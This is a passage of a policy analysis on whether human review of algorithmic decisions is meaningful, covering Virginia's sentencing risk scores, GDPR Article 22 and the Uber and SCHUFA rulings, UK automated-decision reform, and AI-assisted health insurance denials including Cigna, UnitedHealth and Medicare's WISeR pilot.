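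The judge gets the worksheets with a cover page that shows the recommended range and, beneath it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The officer ticks the box if the score falls below a cutoff, which the state's sentencing commission originally set to identify the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. The score itself is further back in the papers. It ranks the defendant against others but does not give a probability of reoffending.

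Judges must give a written reason when they sentence outside the guidelines. If the box recommending diversion is ticked, both diversion and the ordinary jail term fall within the guidelines, so a judge can reject the tool's recommendation without explaining why. If the box is empty, a judge who wants to divert the defendant must normally give a written reason. Since 2009, the legislature has also considered judges' rates of compliance with the guidelines when reviewing them for reappointment. The form makes leniency easy for people with low scores and slightly harder for everyone else, although the judge is formally just as involved in both cases.

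The score can also affect a case before the judge sees the file. Lawyers have it during plea negotiations, and close to nine in ten felony convictions in the period studied came from guilty pleas. If the two sides agree on a specific sentence, the judge can only approve the deal or reject it and pass the case to another judge. The 2025 law also covers prosecution decisions, so the prosecutor is another human decision-maker under the law, but plea negotiations take place in private.

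### What judges do with the scores

Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants whose scores fell just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff shows the recommendation's effect. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Virginia uses a separate score for sex offenders, which can only raise the top of the recommended range. Sex offenders just above one of that score's cutoffs were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 34% longer.

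Judges plainly paid attention, but they did not simply obey. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after its launch. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges appear to have given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, to roughly the same extent. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify dangerous defendants. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time.

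Age explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them high scores, while courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the launch, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, and their relative sentence length rose by 12%. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the figures were 15 points and 53%. Judges prevented about three quarters of the simulated increase by departing from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes their estimate that this reduction would have come with "a small increase in recidivism" and longer relative sentences for the young.

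The 2019 study found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps statewide, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. The gap did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges used their discretion to show leniency more often to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

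*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarizes a similar result in Kentucky, which introduced a pretrial score as a bail reform. Judges ignored the score's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, with no increase in the total number of releases. Virginia has its own pretrial score, which courts in 59 counties outside the state also use, according to *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023).

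Fear of blame may matter as much as prejudice. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have. The researchers suggest that a low score can protect a judge politically, because the judge can point to it if the person reoffends. That might explain why sentences for the sex offenders they studied fell overall after the state introduced a tool that could only authorise longer ones. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines a related worry in bail courts, where a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage the legitimacy of the judge who uses it.

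Almost all of this conduct would have satisfied the 2025 law. The judge who spared a 19-year-old from prison was involved in the decision, as was the judge who showed leniency to a white defendant but not to a Black defendant with an identical score.

### What an override rate can show

An inspector who has no record of officials' reasons might count overrides instead. Suppose a tool gives a wrong recommendation in 50 of 1,000 cases, and officials override 30 recommendations in all. Even if every override corrects an error, 20 errors remain uncorrected. An agency that knows its tool's error rate can therefore calculate the minimum number of errors its officials missed.

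The true number is likely to be higher, because some overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let E be the number of wrong recommendations, O the number of overrides and c the number of overrides that correct an error. If each case has only two possible outcomes, the number of wrong results after review is:

(E − c) + (O − c) = E + O − 2c

Human review reduces the number of wrong results only when more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors and officials override it 30 times. If every override corrects an error, 20 wrong results remain. If only 15 do, the other 15 turn correct results into wrong ones, and the total is 50, the same as with no review. If only 10 do, the total rises to 60.

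A low override rate does not prove that human review is a formality. If a tool errs in 10 of 1,000 cases and a careful judge corrects all ten, she overrides 1% of its recommendations. A judge who changes ten recommendations at random has the same rate. A high rate does not prove that review is good either, since Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the diversion recommendations without any detectable gain in public safety.

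To tell whether a judge reviews recommendations carefully or only appears to, a court needs to know which recommendations were wrong. It could ask a second judge to decide a sample of files without seeing the score, then examine the cases where the two judges and the recommendation don't all agree. It could also withhold the score in a random share of cases to learn whether seeing it changes decisions. Records of the time spent on each file would also help, though a judge may decide an easy case quickly without being careless.

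Errors are also harder to identify in a court than in a hospital. When a clinician relies on AI and misses a tumour, a later scan may reveal it. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court, so the figures include mistaken releases but not needless detentions. An agency that measures overrides only against known failures will tend to conclude that its judges should have been harsher.

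### Loomis, Green and the case for discretion

Wisconsin's supreme court considered the question of human control nine years before Virginia's law, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the trial judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula the vendor kept secret. He argued that being unable to test the tool's accuracy denied him due process. The court upheld the sentence but set conditions for using COMPAS scores. A score may not be the determining factor, the judge must explain what else independently supports the sentence, and any presentence report with a score must include written warnings about the tool's limits.

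*Loomis* does not bind Virginia's courts, but it does better than the Virginia statute on two of the eight questions. The judge must have the warnings in front of her, and a higher court can read her explanation. These conditions are still fairly easy to meet. A judge who has been swayed by a high score can usually find other reasons for the same sentence in the criminal record, and may sincerely believe that those reasons came first. Stevenson and Doleac cite the case to support their remark that courts have placed little restriction on such tools.

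Green thinks the court was wrong to trust judicial discretion, because people cannot do what oversight rules require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and warnings or explanations do not reliably improve their judgment. In his view, the rules also do harm by making a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who made the final decision.

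He would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Defenders of discretion reply that judges know things the score leaves out. A worksheet records that a defendant is 19 and unemployed, but not that he starts a job on Monday or stole under pressure from an older brother. Judges also have aims other than preventing crime. Stevenson and Doleac offer some support for this, arguing that earlier research overestimated judges' mistakes because it counted mercy towards the young as a failure to predict.

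The reply is weaker for bail, where the judge's task is closer to pure prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Some of them may well have had useful context, but most did not use it to make better decisions. The remaining 10% suggests that some judges use discretion well, but a rule that only requires a human to be involved does not identify them.

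Even where the reply is right, it is not a reason to reject Green's proposal. If judges add valuable context, an agency should be able to show that judges with the score do better than judges without it. Virginia could have checked this, because it tried an earlier version of its sentencing tool in six judicial circuits before the statewide launch. When Stevenson and Doleac later examined those circuits, they found much the same pattern as in the rest of the state. An evaluation at the time might have shown legislators that the tool would not reduce the prison population or crime.

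Requiring evidence before a risk score is used can also do harm. It holds the new tool to a test that unaided judges never had to pass, although there is considerable evidence of racial bias in their predictions too. If a score would have reduced that bias, people are harmed each year it is delayed. The harm is smaller in Virginia because its courts already send the worksheets and final sentence in each felony case to the sentencing commission. The commission could publish how often each court follows the diversion recommendation, broken down by age and race, without asking judges to fill in another form.

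## The right to human intervention in European and British data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Virginia's legislators dropped the word "solely" from their bill before they passed it, but European law still depends on it. Article 22 covers hospitals, banks and taxi apps alike, and is little more detailed than South Africa's draft. Yet in 2023 a Dutch appeal court relied on the article to reject Uber's claim that its staff had properly reviewed decisions to remove drivers.

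### What Article 22 allows

The duty falls on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data, which is usually the deployer. The controller may leave a significant decision entirely to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Decisions that use health data, or other sensitive data such as ethnicity, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

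Human intervention in this sense is a review on appeal. If software refuses a loan and the applicant objects, someone at the bank must look at the case and reply, normally within a month.

When police and prosecutors investigate crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Its counterpart to Article 22 is Article 11. This article bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person, or otherwise significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention.

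### The escape through "solely"

A deployer can avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process. If a bank clerk takes part in refusing a loan, neither the ban on solely automated decisions nor the applicant's right to human review applies. The applicant therefore has more rights on paper against a fully automated bank than against one whose clerk confirms four hundred decisions a day. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read "solely" as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires someone who can correct a system from outside.

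EU regulators' guidelines, as Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), treat a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. But the guidelines leave it to a court to decide whether a particular person meets that description.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder still to avoid the rules on automated decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how the agency had reached her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise,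 the agency could have denied making a decision, the lender could have denied that its decision was automated, and the applicant would have had nobody to question.

After SCHUFA, how far the score determined the outcome matters more than whether someone at the bank reviewed the file. The ruling could cover the supplier of a medical risk score that hospital staff almost always follow, but probably not a tool like Virginia's sentencing worksheet, whose recommendations judges often rejected. The court gave no percentage or other test for when reliance becomes strong in cases between these two.

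Even sincere human review can limit a person's right to an explanation. In the Uber litigation, the Dutch appeal court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions applies only when they are solely automated. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes, and that the affected person needs an explanation then too. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch court's interpretation, a patient whose doctor relied heavily on a score cannot use this right to find out how the score worked.

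### How the Amsterdam court judged Uber's reviewers

The Uber case began after the company closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software had flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's information. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the two employees had to agree before Uber could close an account. Based on Uber's description of this process, the district court accepted in 2021 that there had been meaningful human involvement.

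On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view for three of the four drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's finding that Uber had not shown the work of its Kraków team to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court could not point to examples or figures of cases where the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to remove them permanently.

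The remaining driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. No one disputed Uber's statement that the interview took place, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The accounts of the ruling don't report how long the reviewers in Kraków spent on each file or how often they disagreed with the software, so we can't conclude that the reviewers were careless. Uber lost because it claimed to have human review but could not show that the review was real. It makes sense to expect this evidence from deployers because they control the staff records and case files, but Virginia's rule has no equivalent requirement.

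The interview is a less convincing test of human review. It's easy to prove that a phone call happened, and a company could have someone read out the allegation, note the denial and close the account anyway. A radiologist may also review a scan carefully without ever speaking to the patient. The court treated contact as evidence of review in a dispute about fraud, where the driver's explanation matters a great deal, so other deployers should be wary of assuming that a call guarantees compliance.

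The table separates the text of Article 22 and the GDPR's general rules from what regulators and courts have since added.

| Question | Text of the GDPR | Added by guidelines and rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A score can count if its user draws strongly on it |
| Moment | On request, after the decision | Symbolic review beforehand does not avoid Article 22 |
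| Who | Not specified | Someone with competence, which the deployer may have to prove |
| What the person sees | Not specified | No fixed list |
| Power | Not specified | Authority to change the decision |
| Time | Normally a month to answer a request | No minimum for the review itself |
| Record | A general duty to be able to show compliance | A deployer without evidence of real review can lose |
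| Breach | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Court orders to explain the decision, with daily penalties |

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act thus writes into UK statute a test that exists only in guidelines in the EU.

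But less now depends on passing that test. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British company can now automate most significant decisions without fitting them into one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The reform might reduce the number of sham reviewers, because companies now have less to lose by admitting to full automation. But more people will have to ask for a human after the decision has already hurt them.

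The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count. On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. Offering human review on appeal therefore does not make an automated refusal a human decision.

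The ICO has found that practice falls well short of this. It looked at more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. Two months later, the ICO noted evidence in its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The employer findings concern hiring rather than medicine, but Article 22 had applied in Britain for almost eight years by then. If large employers with legal departments still hadn't worked out what it required, the average clinic is unlikely to have done so.

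Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 set separate rules for police forces. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) contains the version in force since February 2026, which uses the same test of meaningful human involvement. It covers decisions with an "adverse legal effect" or a similarly significant adverse effect, so it excludes decisions that only help a suspect. Before the reform, a force needed legal authority to let software take a significant decision alone. Now it needs that authority, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision uses sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or biometrics. Forces must offer much the same safeguards as companies, but they can withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

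Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants a much stricter regime. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers who are worse placed to prevent harm. The government had two months to respond.

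The committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs to be allowed, and practically able, to act on that view in the time available.

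The committee's point about independence is harder to satisfy than anything in the Act. A hospital that followed it literally would probably have to show a nurse the patient's notes before the software's result, at least for a sample of patients.

### A skin clinic and a police diversion scheme

A skin clinic might use software to read each referral letter and photograph, and to send patients with apparently harmless moles back to their family doctor. If no person takes part, both the EU and the UK would probably treat this as a significant decision, because one of those moles may be a melanoma. The photographs are health data, so an EU clinic would need explicit consent or a suitable law. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data in the UK, so the British reform changes little here.

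The clinic then asks a nurse to approve the returned referrals, and she gets through 200 in 50 minutes. That is 15 seconds each, hardly enough time to read the letter. A court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would ask about her training and her authority to keep a patient on the list, and might well find that the software had decided alone. British law should lead to the same result, though the ruling does not bind British courts. An EU patient can also rely on SCHUFA if an outside company supplies a score that the clinic nearly always follows. SCHUFA came too late to bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

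Suppose instead that the nurse takes five minutes over each referral, opens the photograph and sometimes phones the patient. She is now meaningfully involved, so her patients lose the right under data protection law to demand another human review. That seems fair, since they have already had one and can still complain or sue for negligence. The case is harder if she has only one minute per patient. The clinic cannot tell from either regime whether that is enough, and nobody will find out until a harmed patient brings a case.

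In the policing example, a force offers people arrested for minor offences a course instead of prosecution. Software predicts who will reoffend, and anyone it rates as high risk gets no offer. In an EU country, the force could let the software decide alone only if a law authorised it and provided safeguards. A British force could now do so without specific authority, as long as it used no sensitive data. It could leave out ethnicity but keep the suspect's postcode, which isn't legally sensitive but in some cities reveals nearly as much. The committee heard evidence of similar harm in prisons, where profiling disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic prisoners.

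The British force might also argue that missing the course is not an adverse legal effect, because the suspect faced prosecution anyway. That argument should fail, since a likely criminal record is surely a similarly significant effect, but a lawyer would have to make the counterargument.

If the force has a custody sergeant sign each refusal, whether there is enough human involvement depends on what the sergeant does. A sergeant who sees only the word "high" has little basis for disagreeing with it. One who reads the case file and sometimes makes the offer despite the score is probably involved enough under either regime. The suspect, though, is in a poor position to know which kind of review he received. He may not know that there was a score, and he will be more worried about his court date than about a data protection claim.

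### Enforcement after harm

Uber's protocol provides the strongest argument for judging each case afterwards. A regulator writing detailed rules in advance might well have required two trained reviewers, a written procedure, attention to facts beyond the software's signal, and a unanimous decision. Uber could have met nearly all of those requirements. The appeal court wanted signs, beyond Uber's description of the process, that the review had been real.

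But the district court had accepted the same protocol two years earlier. When two courts in one city disagree about it, a hospital lawyer can give a manager little reliable advice. Each ruling also settles only a limited point. The appeal court ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data to set fares and allocate rides. In a new collective action, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22.

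Enforcing the right also takes a long time. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained two of the driver removals and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had sent more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

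A separate complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers reached France's data protection regulator in 2020. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* calls it the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber has ended the practices and appealed.

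This case was also easier because the Dutch authority did not have to decide how much human review is enough. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in suspensions or permanent removals for low ratings. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

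A fine on that scale may push other platforms to hire proper reviewers. It's a weaker threat to a public hospital or a police force, which has no comparable turnover, and the GDPR lets each EU country decide whether regulators can fine public bodies. Six years is also too long for a patient with melanoma to wait. The drivers had a union, a campaign group and lawyers to pursue their case, while a patient whose referral is sent back may never learn that software was involved.

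Rules set in advance could deal with the delay without fixing every detail of the review. A reasonable minimum record would answer the questions that Uber could not answer in court: who reviewed the case, what qualified them, what they looked at besides the software's output, and whether they heard from the person concerned. British ministers could use their power to make regulations to provide that a review without such a record does not count as meaningful. The ICO could then ask a clinic for fifty files before anyone was harmed, and a court could still find against a clinic that had completed the records without reviewing the cases.

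## Human review of health insurance denials in the United States

In many US states, a health insurer must have a company doctor review a claim before refusing to pay for care on medical grounds. These rules specify the decision and the reviewer far more precisely than South Africa's draft or Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, signed off on denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

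### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness, and approves the claims that match. The rest go to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who rejects them in bulk with an electronic signature. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors never opened the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that fifty denials took ten seconds. PXDX is a lookup table and hardly counts as AI today, but a more sophisticated model could send claims to the same directors for denial in bulk.

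Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken her about five years of full-time work at five minutes each.

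Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request for approval before treatment), according to a ProPublica article republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

Cigna called the 2023 reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. The point about timing is fair, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

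The system made financial sense because proper review is expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a full review would have cost. If Cigna had been forced to review each of these claims properly, it would probably have paid most of them instead of hiring more doctors. A real duty to review therefore works partly by making denials more expensive. Some of the tests that insurers cover as a result will be unnecessary, and other customers may pay for them through their premiums.

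Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. For the batch of 300,000, that would mean 15,000 appeals and 285,000 denials that no doctor examined. A right to human intervention on request, like the one in British data protection law, would do little to help patients who don't appeal.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over AI in coverage decisions is against UnitedHealth, another large insurer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes a proposed class action, begun in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth and the company naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court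 Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the dispute is about care after a hospital stay, such as in a nursing home.

In February 2025 the judge allowed some of the claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Those claims depend on the fact that UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The patients are therefore suing to enforce a contractual promise of human review, which an insurer could weaken by rewording its documents.

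UnitedHealth wanted the court to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but the judge refused. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims process. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

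In August, the parties were disputing the patients' argument that members overpaid for their plans. UnitedHealth wanted to use a "filed-rate" defence, roughly that a court may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company could have raised this months earlier. After almost three years, the court had not ruled on whether doctors or software decided the claims.

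### What California, Colorado and Georgia require

State legislators have written rules for AI in utilisation review, in which insurers decide whether care is medically necessary. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) lists seven such laws. California's law came earlier and is more demanding than Colorado's or Georgia's.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) has applied to payment decisions since January 2025, but not to AI that doctors use to treat patients. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide what is medically necessary. Insurers already needed a licensed reviewer before the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 1120 added that the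 reviewer must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

Cigna's method, as the former employees described it, would violate that clause because a doctor who never opened the file did not review the patient's history. The law covers claims made after treatment as well as requests made before it. An inspector could compare the signed denials with computer records of who opened each file.

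An insurer could respond by programming its software to show a three-line summary of the patient's history next to the "deny" button. A doctor who glances at the summary for ten seconds has arguably done a review, but it is unclear under the statute whether that is enough. The statute sets no minimum time, only maximums: five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for care already given.

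Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, prohibits carriers from denying coverage on medical grounds based "solely on the output" of an AI system. A licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional competent in the clinical issue must review and approve the denial, and someone must also review the plan's terms of coverage. The law requires the AI system to base its determination on the patient's clinical record but doesn't expressly require the human reviewer to read that record. A nurse might therefore comply by checking the denial against the plan's terms without reading the record.

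Colorado has stronger record-keeping requirements. An insurer's AI system must produce and keep audit logs, and the insurer must tell state agencies where in the process it uses AI, its reviewers' qualifications, and whether a human must approve each adverse decision. The last disclosure seems redundant, since the law already requires human approval. The law may include it because the approval clause mentions only carriers, while the disclosure duty also covers pharmacy benefit managers and other firms that review claims.

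The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), also effective in January 2027, bars software from issuing an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". A 2021 state law already required clinical peers to review denials. These peers are healthcare providers licensed in a relevant specialty, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026). This qualification may be stricter than California's, but "participates" is about as weak as Virginia's "involvement", because a specialist who only signs at the end has participated. The act also forbids AI to "supersede" the peer's judgment, but this doesn't help if the peer always agrees with the AI.

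| | California SB 1120 | Colorado HB26-1139 | Georgia SB 444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must review | A licensed physician or other licensed professional, competent in the clinical issue | A licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional, competent in the clinical issue | A human review agent, with a clinical peer taking part |
| What they must consult | The provider's recommendation, the medical history and the patient's circumstances | The plan's terms of coverage | Not specified in the act |
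| Decisions covered | Denials, delays and modifications | Denials | Adverse determinations |
| Minimum effort | The items above, with no minimum time | None beyond review and approval | None |
| Who may inspect | State health regulators, who must also check compliance during periodic on-site surveys | No new inspection power, but state agencies receive disclosures | No new inspection power |
| Breach | A penalty for each failure; a crime if a health plan violates the law wilfully | No penalty in the new section | No penalty in the new section |

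All three states allow software to approve claims, though California's wording is ambiguous. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which could include approvals. Another provision allows ordinary plan staff to approve requests, so legislators probably didn't mean to require a licensed professional for every approval.

California also requires a denial notice sent to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This rule is easy to follow and useful, because a medical director who denies 60,000 claims in a month would find it hard to keep up that pace if each notice listed a direct line.

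### Medicare's WISeR pilot

State insurance laws do not govern traditional Medicare, which the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs. In January 2026, CMS started a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services in its first year, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can request approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six private companies, one per state, assess the requests using AI.

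In its WISeR pilot, CMS requires human review only when the recommendation is not to pay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025) says an appropriately licensed clinician must review any such recommendation using "standardized, transparent, and evidence-based procedures". Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste* reports that CMS officials did not clarify the nature or extent of this review at a public session on the pilot in July 2025.

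The rules do have some protections outside the review. According to Katten's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model*, a doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times at the company's expense, and CMS audits decisions and can remove companies that are often wrong.

However, CMS pays each company a share of the money that Medicare saves through that company's refusals, and nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. EFF found in those records that poor quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%. The company therefore earns more when the clinician who is supposed to check the software agrees to refuse.

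The companies have been slow so far, and the other results are ambiguous. They had three days to answer a request, but many took longer, and one request waited 83 days. Two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. The Washington contractor, Virtix, approved 47% of the requests it decided, according to *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, a paper from the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, which wants to end the pilot.

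CMS noticed some of this itself and wrote to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson (2026), *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told Virtix that blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns" raised questions about whether the company was following CMS guidance. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It replied that the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But hospitals surveyed by the Washington State Hospital Association reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

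Use of the targeted services has fallen. A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Use of services that needed no approval did not change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the pilot is probably the cause. The fall could come from sound refusals, wrong refusals, long waits, or doctors who stopped requesting approval. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

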